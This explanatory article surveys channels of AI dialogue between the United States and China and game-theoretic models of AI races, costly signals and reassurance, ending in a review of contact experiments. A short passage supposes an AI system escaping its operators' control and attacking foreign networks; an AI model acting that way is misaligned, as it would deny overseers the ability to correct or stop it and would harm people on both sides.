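# Dialogue between AI developers and governments during geopolitical rivalry

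## The channels and who takes part in them

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A fairly small number of AI developers, which are companies and laboratories, train these models, and the leading ones work in the United States and China. The two countries are rivals in trade, military planning and AI, so each government tries to find out what the other country's models can do and what the other government wants them for. Some of that knowledge comes from intelligence work and published research, and some comes from contact through official talks, meetings of experts, dealings between companies, and travel by students and other visitors.

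Contact between rival governments varies with their political relations. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two governments had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on AI. When few people on each side regularly meet or check claims with the other, officials have to guess more. They may make a worst-case assumption, planning as if the rival's most dangerous plausible intention or capability were real. Whether limited contact leads to such planning, and whether more talk would help, may depend on who is talking and what they know.

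### Kinds of channel

Diplomats sort contacts between states by "track". The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined "track two" in 1981 to distinguish unofficial meetings from the work of professional diplomats, which he called track one.

Track one is direct communication between official representatives of governments. American and Chinese officials held a track-one meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

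In track 1.5 dialogues, some serving officials join outside experts but take part in a private capacity, as staff of the United States Institute of Peace explain. The third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue, in Beijing in August 2026, had AI on its agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). "Private capacity" can be an exaggeration, since the head of the Chinese Communist Party's International Department led the Chinese delegation, according to the consultancy Kreab's newsletter *Weekly China Insight* (2026), which puts attendance at about 40.

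Track two brings together experts, former officials and scientists who hope to inform policy, with no serving officials. The Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a track-two dialogue on AI since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

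Participants in track 1.5 and track two meetings cannot bind a government. According to USIP, they can go beyond official talking points, test ideas before anyone has to take responsibility for them, and keep talking when official talks have broken down. Their discussions influence policy only if a participant passes on the results by briefing officials, writing a memo, or publishing an article, a step practitioners call transfer. The standard example is the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which grew out of track two discussions before governments took over, according to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

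Two more channels matter for AI but don't fit neatly into the track scheme. One is the company channel, which is direct contact between an AI developer and a foreign government, or between a developer and the developers or experts of a rival state. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*, relaying New York Times reporting, says that at a closed-door meeting in Singapore in 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed the American developer Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model the company had withheld from the public, and that Anthropic refused.

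An incident channel is an agreed line for one government to warn another of a serious AI incident. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set one up. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements together. Their wording is nearly the same, but the White House uses "SI" wherever the Chinese text uses "AI". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

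Meetings do not always stay within one of these channels. The Singapore meeting was a track-two dialogue hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, but the request made there briefly turned it into a company channel. American officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. If they were right, a government was speaking to a company through a private person, and we cannot rely on the label "track two" to identify whom the company was dealing with.

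### Four relations

Each contact can be classified by the two parties it connects. Among two governments and two sets of developers, four relationships are worth following.

Governments speaking to each other can pass on messages that need authority, such as warnings, commitments, and statements of what a leader will or will not do. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that this was not a formal agreement. Each side already favoured the policy for its own reasons, and they negotiated only when and where to announce it. A later understanding is even looser. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved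 in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this.

Officials are much less able to pass on technical knowledge, partly because they lack it and partly because they have good reason to withhold it. The United States and China have also not settled basic terms. Before the first AI talks of Trump's second term, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two countries to try to agree on a definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

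Developers exchange far more with their own governments. American developers give government testers access to their models, and the government can in return provide classified knowledge, which no company has, of what a dangerous answer would look like. The best-developed case in Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which covers most of these arrangements, is nuclear. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether they could aid nuclear or radiological proliferation. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers, on a voluntary basis, to give the government up to 30 days of access before release for classified tests of cyber capability. OpenAI wants the United States to go further and require government evaluation of the most advanced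 models, according to The Star's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI governance body with US, China* (2026).

Even when a developer and a government work closely together, their relationship can be unpredictable. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred non-US nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries, and Anthropic suspended access. Accounts differ on how the ban ended. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the Commerce Department removed the restrictions on both models less than three weeks later. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in mid-July that Mythos 5 was still limited to approved users in the United States.

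Asia Society warns that the more closely American developers work with American security agencies, the easier it is for Beijing to conclude that these companies have become part of the national-security state. A Chinese official who thinks so will discount whatever the companies tell him.

A developer has very little contact with the rival's government. It can explain its published safety practices and listen to questions, but it cannot speak for its own state or hand over a model without risking trouble at home. Officials at the White House National Security Council were alarmed just to hear of the Singapore request, even though Anthropic had turned it down. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Chinese institutions were also absent from the launch of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic set up to help organisations harden their software against attacks that Mythos makes possible. By July 2026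 the project had 150 members in 15 countries.

Developers on the two sides have the most to say to one another, since they face the same engineering problems. They could compare how they test a model before release, how they organise "red teams" (groups who try to make a model misbehave), and what went wrong. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* recommends that international industry groups consider admitting Chinese companies or setting up a separate track with them, above all on content provenance (identifying where a piece of content came from). Some comparison happens without any meeting. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the Shanghai AI Laboratory's results on tests for extreme risks resembled his own company's.

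Discussing AI safety with a rival is risky because safety knowledge and capability knowledge overlap. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) name two dangers. The first is proliferation, which means spreading knowledge of how to build systems with more offensive or dual-use capability ("dual-use" means serving both harmful and beneficial ends). The second is unintended capabilities disclosure, which means revealing, against a government's wishes, how advanced its country or its developers are. Their example of proliferation is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its behaviour. The method makes a model both safer and more useful, so an engineer who explains it well to a rival shares both kinds of knowledge. Both dangers also exist in track-two meetings between academics, for which Guest and Williams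 wrote the paper. They still consider many topics fairly safe to discuss, including risk assessment before release, outside audits, national regulation, and red lines that no developer should cross. Even in official talks, Singer would withhold the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive data from a model and the specialist knowledge fed into models in fields such as biology.

### Who knows, and who may negotiate

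In most earlier arms and technology talks, states owned the weapons or technology under discussion. Frontier AI belongs to private firms, which are, in Singer's words, "the world's foremost experts on the products they are building". Testing is young and has few common standards, and models change after release as developers update them and users discover new abilities. So the people who know how a given model behaves in tests mostly work for the company that made it, and published results do not give outsiders the same knowledge. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results alongside any release in the past year, according to a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, cited in a Jewish World Review column.

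Asia Society's analysts call the result an expertise-authority gap. In both countries, the bodies that understand model testing tend not to be the ones with political or regulatory power. The table lists the main bodies, based on the analysts' account as of mid-2026.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department; National Nuclear Security Administration, in the Energy Department | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and other technical institutes |
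| Security | National Security Agency (NSA); Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency; Office of the National Cyber Director | Ministry of State Security; Ministry of Public Security; the armed forces |
| Industry and trade | Commerce Department; White House science office | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT); National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC); Ministry of Commerce |
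| Clearing AI services for the public | No agency holds this power | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) |
| Talks with the other side | Treasury; State Department | Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Final political say | The president | Xi Jinping, with senior colleagues such as Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang |

On the American side, CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has the most testing expertise in government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. But it does not license models, and it has little political protection. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing evaluation reports for the time being. Bessent at the Treasury leads the talks with China because the AI dialogue came out of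 trade negotiations he was already running. The Treasury has no tradition of AI work, and his staff is small. The NSA has both technical skill and bureaucratic influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for opening talks with a rival.

China divides this work among several bodies. The CAC decides which generative AI services may reach the public, and its main concerns are information control and data security. MIIT and the NDRC handle industry and planning. The Foreign Ministry represents China abroad, but it lacks both the rank to direct these bodies and the staff to assess a model, and it relies on university experts. Much of the technical work on extreme risks takes place in institutes that belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network unveiled in February 2025. CnAISDA itself does not test models, though several of its members do. CAISI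 therefore has no counterpart agency in China, and the closest equivalent is this network of institutes.

According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to Geneva in 2024, the Chinese brought foreign-policy officials, and the two sides had come for different conversations. That fits the idea of a gap, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that Beijing wanted something else from the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* leans towards the second explanation, saying that China treated the talks as one pillar of a steadier relationship while the United States treated them as specialised risk management. Asia Society's analysts claim that officials without technical backing cannot produce results even when leaders want them, but not that organisational structure matters more than mistrust.

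The usual remedy is to involve the developers. Singer wants the US government to work closely with them when preparing talks, partly to avoid giving away secrets by accident, but adds that officials should keep the companies' own interests in mind. The warning deserves some weight, because a developer that advises its government on what the rival can do also has a commercial stake in how alarmed that government is.

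### Three disputes in the background

Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways that its developers and operators cannot correct or stop. People in both China and the United States have raised this concern. China's national cybersecurity standards committee included it in the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2025. VOA quotes a November 2026 essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on the danger that humanity loses control to far more capable systems. Rival states face a further difficulty because an AI system that attacks foreign networks outside its operators' control looks, to the target, much like one that is following orders.

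Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips and related technology abroad. The United States restricts China's access to the best chips but licenses some sales, such as those of Nvidia's H200 processors. Chinese officials have wanted relief from these controls, and Singer says the Chinese delegation came to Geneva to seek it. He rejects any exchange of chips for safety promises, and MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chips out of the risk talks altogether. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models used the same body of law, so "export control" can now also mean a limit on who may use a model.

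Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. It requires many answers from the target model, but no stolen files. American officials count distillation of US models among their grievances against China. It also helps explain why requests for access are so poorly received. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a model's safety properly without access to it, which is a reasonable, though limited, argument. Asia Society's analysts observe that people in Washington can easily take such arguments as pressure to hand over sensitive technology.

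### What contact might change

People who call for more dialogue often say that it builds "understanding" or "trust". Those words cover at least three different things, and a channel can be good for one and useless for the others.

Test results and technical exchange can inform each side about what its rival's models can do and how soon they will do more. Guest and Williams note that a race may be most intense when each side overestimates the other, which is a reason to disclose capabilities. But they also note that a state that learns exactly what its rival has may feel free to act more boldly, or may learn where to strike.

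Another is knowledge of what the rival intends to do with its capabilities. Bessent said that the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Intentions are harder to learn than capabilities, because a hostile government can make a reassuring statement as easily as a peaceful one can. Private meetings may allow more candour, but a scholar at a track-two meeting may be sincere and still not know what her government has decided.

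The last is the ability to reach someone in a crisis. Speakers at CISS have warned that, given the mistrust between major powers, a cyber incident involving AI could easily look like deliberate escalation. The United States and China already have a leaders' hotline and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a separate line, arguing that the existing ones fall short in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. The line agreed in September 2026 might fill that need, but shortly before the Shenzhen summit EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert. A contributor to China-US Focus doubts the value of any such line, given how earlier crisis links between the two countries have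 performed. Even if the line works, whether the official who answers believes that an incident was an accident depends on what they already think of the other side's capabilities and intentions.

Six kinds of evidence bear on whether contact changes any of this, and they are good for different things:

- Formal models, in which theorists state what each side knows and wants and work out how it would act, can show whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions. They cannot show that real governments meet those assumptions.
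- Experiments let researchers vary contact or information while holding the rest fixed, so they are the best evidence on cause. The open question is how far results from volunteers carry over to officials.
- Historical cases involve real leaders and real stakes. Each has many causes at once, and there are few of them.
- Counts of students, visits and meetings can establish whether contact is shrinking, though not what anyone learned from it.
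- Testimony from participants is often the only evidence of what happened behind closed doors. It comes from people with some reason to believe that their meetings mattered.
- The record of official talks fixes who met, when, and what they were willing to announce. It is a poor guide to what they said in private.

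## What formal models say about information and mistrust

Most formal work on mistrust between states is older than frontier AI, and much of it starts from the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make its neighbours less safe. Suppose a government buys missiles because it fears an attack. Its neighbours can see the missiles but can't tell why it bought them, so they buy missiles too, and the first government takes their purchases as proof that it was right to worry.

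*The Security Dilemma Revisited* discusses the spiral model of Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, in which two states that want only security can push each other into competition and bad relations. Jervis contrasted it with a deterrence model, in which one state wants to expand and acts when it doubts that others will resist. The two models lead to opposite advice. In a spiral, a government should reassure its rival, but reassuring an expansionist may look like weakness and invite further demands. An arms build-up looks much the same in both cases, so a government has to learn about its rival's intentions from other evidence.

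*Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) also describes conditions that ease the dilemma. States are more likely to cooperate when being exploited would do them little harm, when they would gain much from cooperation, and when each expects the other to cooperate. Cooperation is also more likely when defence is easier than attack, and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones, because a state that only wants to be safe can then arm itself without alarming others. Frontier AI meets the last condition poorly because so much of it is dual-use, and a visitor to a data centre cannot tell from the machines whether the owner intends to use them for defence or attack.

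### Talk and costly signals

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why a government may learn little by asking its rival what it is planning. War destroys lives and wealth, so under very broad conditions there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. If both knew how a war would go, they could divide whatever is in dispute accordingly. But each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reasons to misrepresent them. Fearon's other explanation for war is a commitment problem, in which a state may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep to a bargain later.

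Game Theory 101's *How does incomplete information cause war?* points out that a state's claims about its strength carry no information, because a weak state may exaggerate to win concessions while strong states make the same claims truthfully. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes earlier models in which states arm in private or keep their capabilities secret to get better terms, even where this makes war more likely.

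Theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to lie. If two governments agree on which telephone number to ring after an AI incident, both want the call to go through, so each can trust the number the other gives. But a government would say "We have no secret programme" whether or not it had one, so the statement doesn't change what the listener believes. When the two sides' interests overlap only in part, the listener can trust the speaker where they overlap and should be wary elsewhere.

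A costly signal is an act that a hostile state would find too expensive to imitate. For it to reveal what kind of state is sending it, two conditions have to hold:

- A peaceful state gains more from being believed than the act costs it.
- A hostile state gains less from being believed than the act would cost it.

Opening a laboratory to inspectors might credibly signal peaceful intent, because a peaceful state would lose some commercial secrets, while a hostile one would also lose the advantage of surprise. The signal works only if a peaceful state is willing to accept its loss and a hostile state is not. No state sends the signal if the loss deters even peaceful ones, and inspectors' access can't distinguish the two types if hostile states are willing to grant it too.

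Effort alone does not guarantee sincerity. A summit takes months of work and a good deal of political capital, but it is weak evidence of good intentions if a hostile government would willingly make the same effort to make its rival less wary.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a government thinks there is a 0.3 probability that its rival is running a secret crash programme in AI. It can race, which means spending heavily and cutting its safety tests short, or it can hold back. If it races and the rival has no programme, it wastes 10 units. If it holds back and the rival does have one, it is unprepared and loses 50. It loses nothing in the other two cases.

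Write $p$ for the probability that the programme exists. Racing then has an expected loss of $10(1-p)$, and holding back has an expected loss of $50p$. The government should race when

$$50p > 10(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

At $p = 0.3$, the government races even though it thinks the rival probably has no programme. It doesn't have to be paranoid or badly informed about the odds to plan for the worst case, because being caught out is five times as bad as a false alarm.

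Now suppose that some of its scientists visit the rival's laboratories. If there is no programme, they bring home a reassuring report with probability 0.8. If there is one, the rival still manages to stage a reassuring visit with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the government's belief after a reassuring report:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.3}{0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.09}{0.65} \approx 0.14.$$

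This is below 1/6, so the government holds back. If the scientists return without reassurance, the same rule gives $0.21/0.35 = 0.6$, and the government races with more conviction than before.

The visit modestly reduces the government's expected loss, from 7 to 5.9. The chance of a needless race falls much more, from 0.7 to 0.14. But the government now has a 0.09 chance of being caught unprepared by a hidden programme, a risk it did not run when it was racing regardless. An official who expects to be blamed for a surprise, but not for wasted money, may not want the visit.

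The result is also sensitive to the model's numbers. If a rival with a secret programme could produce the reassuring report more than about 37% of the time, instead of 30%, even that report would leave the government's belief above 1/6, and it would race whatever its scientists said. The same happens if the government starts out slightly more suspicious, with a prior above about 0.35, or if the loss from being caught unprepared exceeds about 62. The visit therefore changes the decision only for a government that was already fairly close to indifferent between racing and not racing.

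Repeated contact works better than a single visit. If the loss from being caught is 100, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 0.09, and one reassuring visit is no longer enough. A second would lower the belief to about 0.06, and the government would hold back. But this calculation treats the visits as independent. A rival that has worked out how to fool one delegation can probably fool the next in the same way, in which case the second report adds little.

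In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects that it will be hard to verify that a government is not running its own AI programme, since a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may well keep them out of classified research too. The Soviet Union, for example, ran its biological weapons programme in closed cities that most maps left out. But Barnett also notes that fairly few researchers can advance the frontier at present, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them without anyone noticing. If so, scientists who regularly meet their foreign colleagues could learn more from who has stopped attending than from an official tour of a research site. They would learn less this way if AI systems took over much of the research.

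When contact is thin, the government in the example has no evidence with which to update its prior of 0.3. Because the losses are unequal, that prior is enough for it to act on its suspicion, even if the rival does nothing alarming. A cancelled visit need not be evidence of a programme. A rival without one might refuse a visit to protect trade secrets, and the more often innocent states refuse, the less a refusal should raise suspicion.

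### When more knowledge makes a race more dangerous

The example counts only the government's own losses. Racing may also raise the chance of an accident that harms everyone, and in models that include this risk, better information can make outcomes worse.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and it chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.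 A large $\mu$ means differences in capability matter a lot compared with what a team can gain by skimping on safety.

The three authors solve for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone, under three assumptions about what the teams know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses $s = \mu/(en)$.
- If each team knows only its own capability $x$, it chooses $s = x/(en - e + 1)$.
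- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses $s = \Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team.

In all three cases $s$ stops at 1. Putting numbers for two teams into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity $e$ | Spread of capability $\mu$ | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
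| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, because a team that has no idea where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would work. That is much harder to say of companies that now constantly test and compare their models. For two countries with active programmes, the useful comparison is between the last two columns, and more contact about capabilities would move them from the second-to-last column towards the last.

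Letting teams see each other's capability can make the race safer or more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones gamble, so a disaster requires a weak team to win, which happens only if all the teams are weak. When teams can see each other's capability, they gamble if they are close together. With a large $\mu$, a close race is more likely than one in which every team is weak. Openness therefore makes the race more dangerous in the second and fourth rows, but safer in the third, where enmity is moderate and capability matters less.

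Enmity affects risk more than information does in some of these cases. At $\mu = 2$, two fully hostile teams that know only their own capabilities face a 33% risk. If they know both teams' capabilities and their enmity is halved, the risk is 23%. Lower enmity always reduces risk in this model, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They also note that secrecy about capabilities can hinder trust, which makes it hard to get the benefits of both.

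Emery-Xu and his co-authors object to one assumption in particular. In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the highest score wins for certain, whereas real research involves luck. They keep most of the set-up, limit it to two states, and let the chance of winning depend on the gap in performance:

$$\Pr(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}}$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, $k$ is a state's capability minus its safety, and $m$ is the "decisiveness" of the race. If one state leads by 0.5 in $k$, it wins 62% of the time when $m$ is 1 and 95% of the time when $m$ is 6. At $m = 0$ both states are equally likely to win, and as $m$ grows without limit the model approaches the earlier one.

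The extra variable changes the result on openness. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, with $\mu$ at 1.44 and strong enmity of 0.9, the ranking reverses at $m = 6$. As luck becomes more important, a narrow leader's chance of winning falls quickly, so it gains less from cutting corners. It restores its safety measures, and its rival does the same. States that don't know each other's capabilities adjust more slowly. Risk is still no higher when states don't know their own capabilities than when they do.

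They illustrate the pattern with four historical races, one for each combination of small or large gap and private or public information. Their example of a large perceived gap with private information is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted about its missile production, the US Air Force believed it was behind, and the United States built fast. By 1961 the Americans had 40 missiles to the Soviets' four. Sputnik, a public success in a close race, pushed President Eisenhower to give priority to a satellite programme that he had let drift. The cases make the mechanism easier to grasp but hardly test it, because there is only one per combination and the modellers chose them.

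Nobody has measured decisiveness, $m$, for frontier AI, and there are arguments for both a high and a low value. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology improves step by step on an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works. Frontier AI has had long stretches that look like step-by-step improvement, but researchers disagree about whether current methods will lead to the most powerful systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that states' beliefs about $m$ drive their behaviour. In their reading of the atomic bomb project, American scientists published freely while success was doubtful, and became secretive and less careful once it looked achievable.

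*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to pursue superintelligence and reaches a similar conclusion about the technology itself. States that are certain superintelligence can be built are more inclined to race. Moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational under a wider range of conditions, because neither side is sure there is anything to win. A delegation that returns from a rival's laboratory convinced that superintelligence is coming could therefore make a race more likely, even if it reports nothing about who is ahead.

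Knowing what a rival is doing can also make a race less dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that push a technology forward while the risk of a common disaster grows. When that risk is high compared with profits, each firm would stop if the others did. But because firms cannot see clearly whether a rival has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going and waits for another to give up first. This suggests that dialogue should separate disclosures about how good a country's models are from disclosures about whether it is keeping to a limit, which people tend to lump together. Capability results can prompt close rivals to speed up, whereas the firms in *Racing to Ruin* lack reliable information about restraint.

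*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some early evidence on whether people behave as race models predict. Participants' unsafe choices followed their position in the competition, not the level of risk. That fits better with the idea that perceived rank drives corner-cutting than with the idea that players weigh the danger carefully before they decide.

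### Reassurance before a large shift in power

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) addresses a harder problem than mistrust about what a rival is doing now, which is mistrust about what a country might do after AI has made it far stronger than everyone else. It considers the possibility that the United States gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way on any issue and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest don't claim that this will happen, and they say it is not at all clear that it is possible. But a rival that fears this outcome might attack while it still can, so the United States may want to show convincingly that it would not use such power to threaten other countries' survival.

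They see four uses for diplomacy here. Regular talks give a rival some evidence about American aims, because a benign reading of those aims becomes a little more likely when officials stress the same goals for a long time. Talks can draw attention to benefits that the rival would share, such as progress against disease. They provide the relationships and forums in which governments can negotiate and monitor commitments backed by more than words. They also let American officials find out whether anyone believes their assurances and whether the other side is considering a preventive attack. The last two uses may be the most valuable, since neither requires the rival to take an American statement at face value.

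Patell and Guest also acknowledge that a private assurance is cheap talk, and that it counts for less as the stakes rise. Even a sincere assurance describes only present intentions, and the rival worries about how Washington will behave once it has no one to fear. Patell and Guest divide this worry into a power-shift problem, where breaking a promise would hurt Washington today but do it little harm later, and a type-shift problem, where new leaders take over or the old ones change their minds. Continuing talks help somewhat with the type-shift problem, because each meeting gives the rival new evidence about whether Washington's aims have changed.

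Costly signals can also fail, and the paper's appendices prove why with a short game. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal that lowers its own payoff by $m$ (unrelated to the decisiveness above). State B then either attacks, in which case each side loses $c$, or waits. If B waits, A gains the decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth $V_D$ to an aggressive A, and B loses $V_B$, which is more than $c$.

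If A pays the cost up front whatever happens later, as when it spends money on a gesture of goodwill, the signal never separates the two types. An aggressive A has more to gain from avoiding an early war, because such a war would end its chance of domination. It will therefore pay at least as much as a restrained A would, so the second condition for a costly signal fails. Spreading the payments over the coming years doesn't help, because A still pays regardless of what it does.

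Penalties that A incurs only if it breaks its word work differently. When $m \geq V_D$, even an aggressive A prefers to leave its advantage unused, and B can safely wait. B learns nothing about A's character in this equilibrium and doesn't need to, because the commitment works by changing what A would gain. The difficulty is finding a large enough penalty. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country benefits, and a dominant state has less reason to care what foreigners think of it.

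Patell and Guest therefore also consider putting assets in escrow, where the United States would lose them if it broke the commitment. The United States might place a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host could seize or destroy them. They call this speculative and point out that a state strong enough to dominate its rivals might also be strong enough to take the chips back.

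The type-shift problem brings back a threshold like the one in the worked example. If a restrained A may turn aggressive with probability $p$, then B waits only when

$$p \leq \frac{c}{V_B}.$$

If domination would cost B five times as much as an early war, a probability above 20% is enough to make B attack. (In the worked example the threshold is 1/6 because racing costs the government nothing when the programme is real, whereas war costs B the same either way.)

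Those proofs assume that A will gain the advantage. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible in practice, because a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use one aggressively. If, purely for illustration, each of these has an even chance and they are independent, the probability that all three hold is one in eight, which is already below 20%. Modest reassurance might then keep a nervous government below its threshold, though it would do little to sway one that is already convinced. Reassurance can also backfire. For example, new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead a rival to conclude that such weapons are on the way.

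### What the models assume and leave out

All of these models treat a state as one person with one set of beliefs. In the worked example, the government bases its decision on whatever the scientists learn. In practice, the transfer from experts to officials can fail, so a visit can teach the scientists a great deal without changing the government's beliefs.

The race models also assume that both sides know how hostile they are to each other. In *Racing to the Precipice* and in Emery-Xu's model, $e$ and its equivalent are fixed numbers that everybody can see, and only capability is ever hidden. The spiral model, by contrast, is about states that overestimate each other's hostility. The race models rule out that mistake, so they cannot be used to estimate the value of correcting it through dialogue. Their finding that openness can be dangerous is therefore about capability, and gives no reason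 to avoid conversations about intentions.

Both models also assume that safety and performance trade off one for one. That fits some safety work, which does slow a developer down, but not a method like reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improves both. In the basic version of each model, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let a careless loser cause one too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each side suffers only part of the harm from its own shortcuts. That version is probably closer to the AI case, since several developers in each country release AI systems.

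Formal models also depend on estimates they can't provide. A model can show that a government should race if the probability of a secret programme is above 1/6, but not whether Chinese or American officials put that probability at 5% or 50%, or how much they think they would lose by being late. In the worked example, moving the prior from 0.30 to 0.36 reverses the recommendation, and no government's private estimates are anywhere near that precise.

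It also assumes that officials revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Real people may ignore a reassuring report, or accept it too readily because they liked their hosts. Only observation can show whether contact, or an exercise such as taking the rival's perspective, changes judgements at all.

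## What experiments show about contact with a rival

Psychologists have studied contact between hostile groups since the 1940s, usually to find out whether it reduces prejudice. In 1954 the American psychologist Gordon Allport set out what became known as the contact hypothesis, which holds that some kinds of contact reduce prejudice. He expected prejudice to fall when members of a majority and a minority met as equals in pursuit of common goals, and to fall much further if law, custom or the local atmosphere supported the contact and people came to see that they had interests in common.

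A track-two dialogue on AI meets some of these conditions. The participants are roughly equal in status, and they share some goals on subjects such as AI accidents. Official support depends on the state of relations.

### Contact and prejudice

*A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) pools 515 studies of about 250,000 people in 38 countries. The average correlation between contact and prejudice was −0.21, and in 94% of the studies people with more contact were less prejudiced. If half the people in a sample had had contact with the other group and half hadn't, a correlation of −0.21 would mean that a random person from the first half was less prejudiced than a random person from the second about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

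A correlation like this could arise because tolerant people seek out members of other groups. Pettigrew and Tropp tested for that, and for a bias towards publishing positive results, and concluded that neither explained the pattern. The experiments in their pool gave a stronger average correlation of −0.33. But Lowe (2024) points out in *Has intergroup contact delivered* that most of the studies had no clean way to separate cause from effect.

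Paluck, Green and Green applied a stricter standard in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (2019), keeping only studies that randomly assigned people to contact and measured the results after a delay. Just 27 studies qualified, and nearly two thirds of them were newer than the 2006 review.

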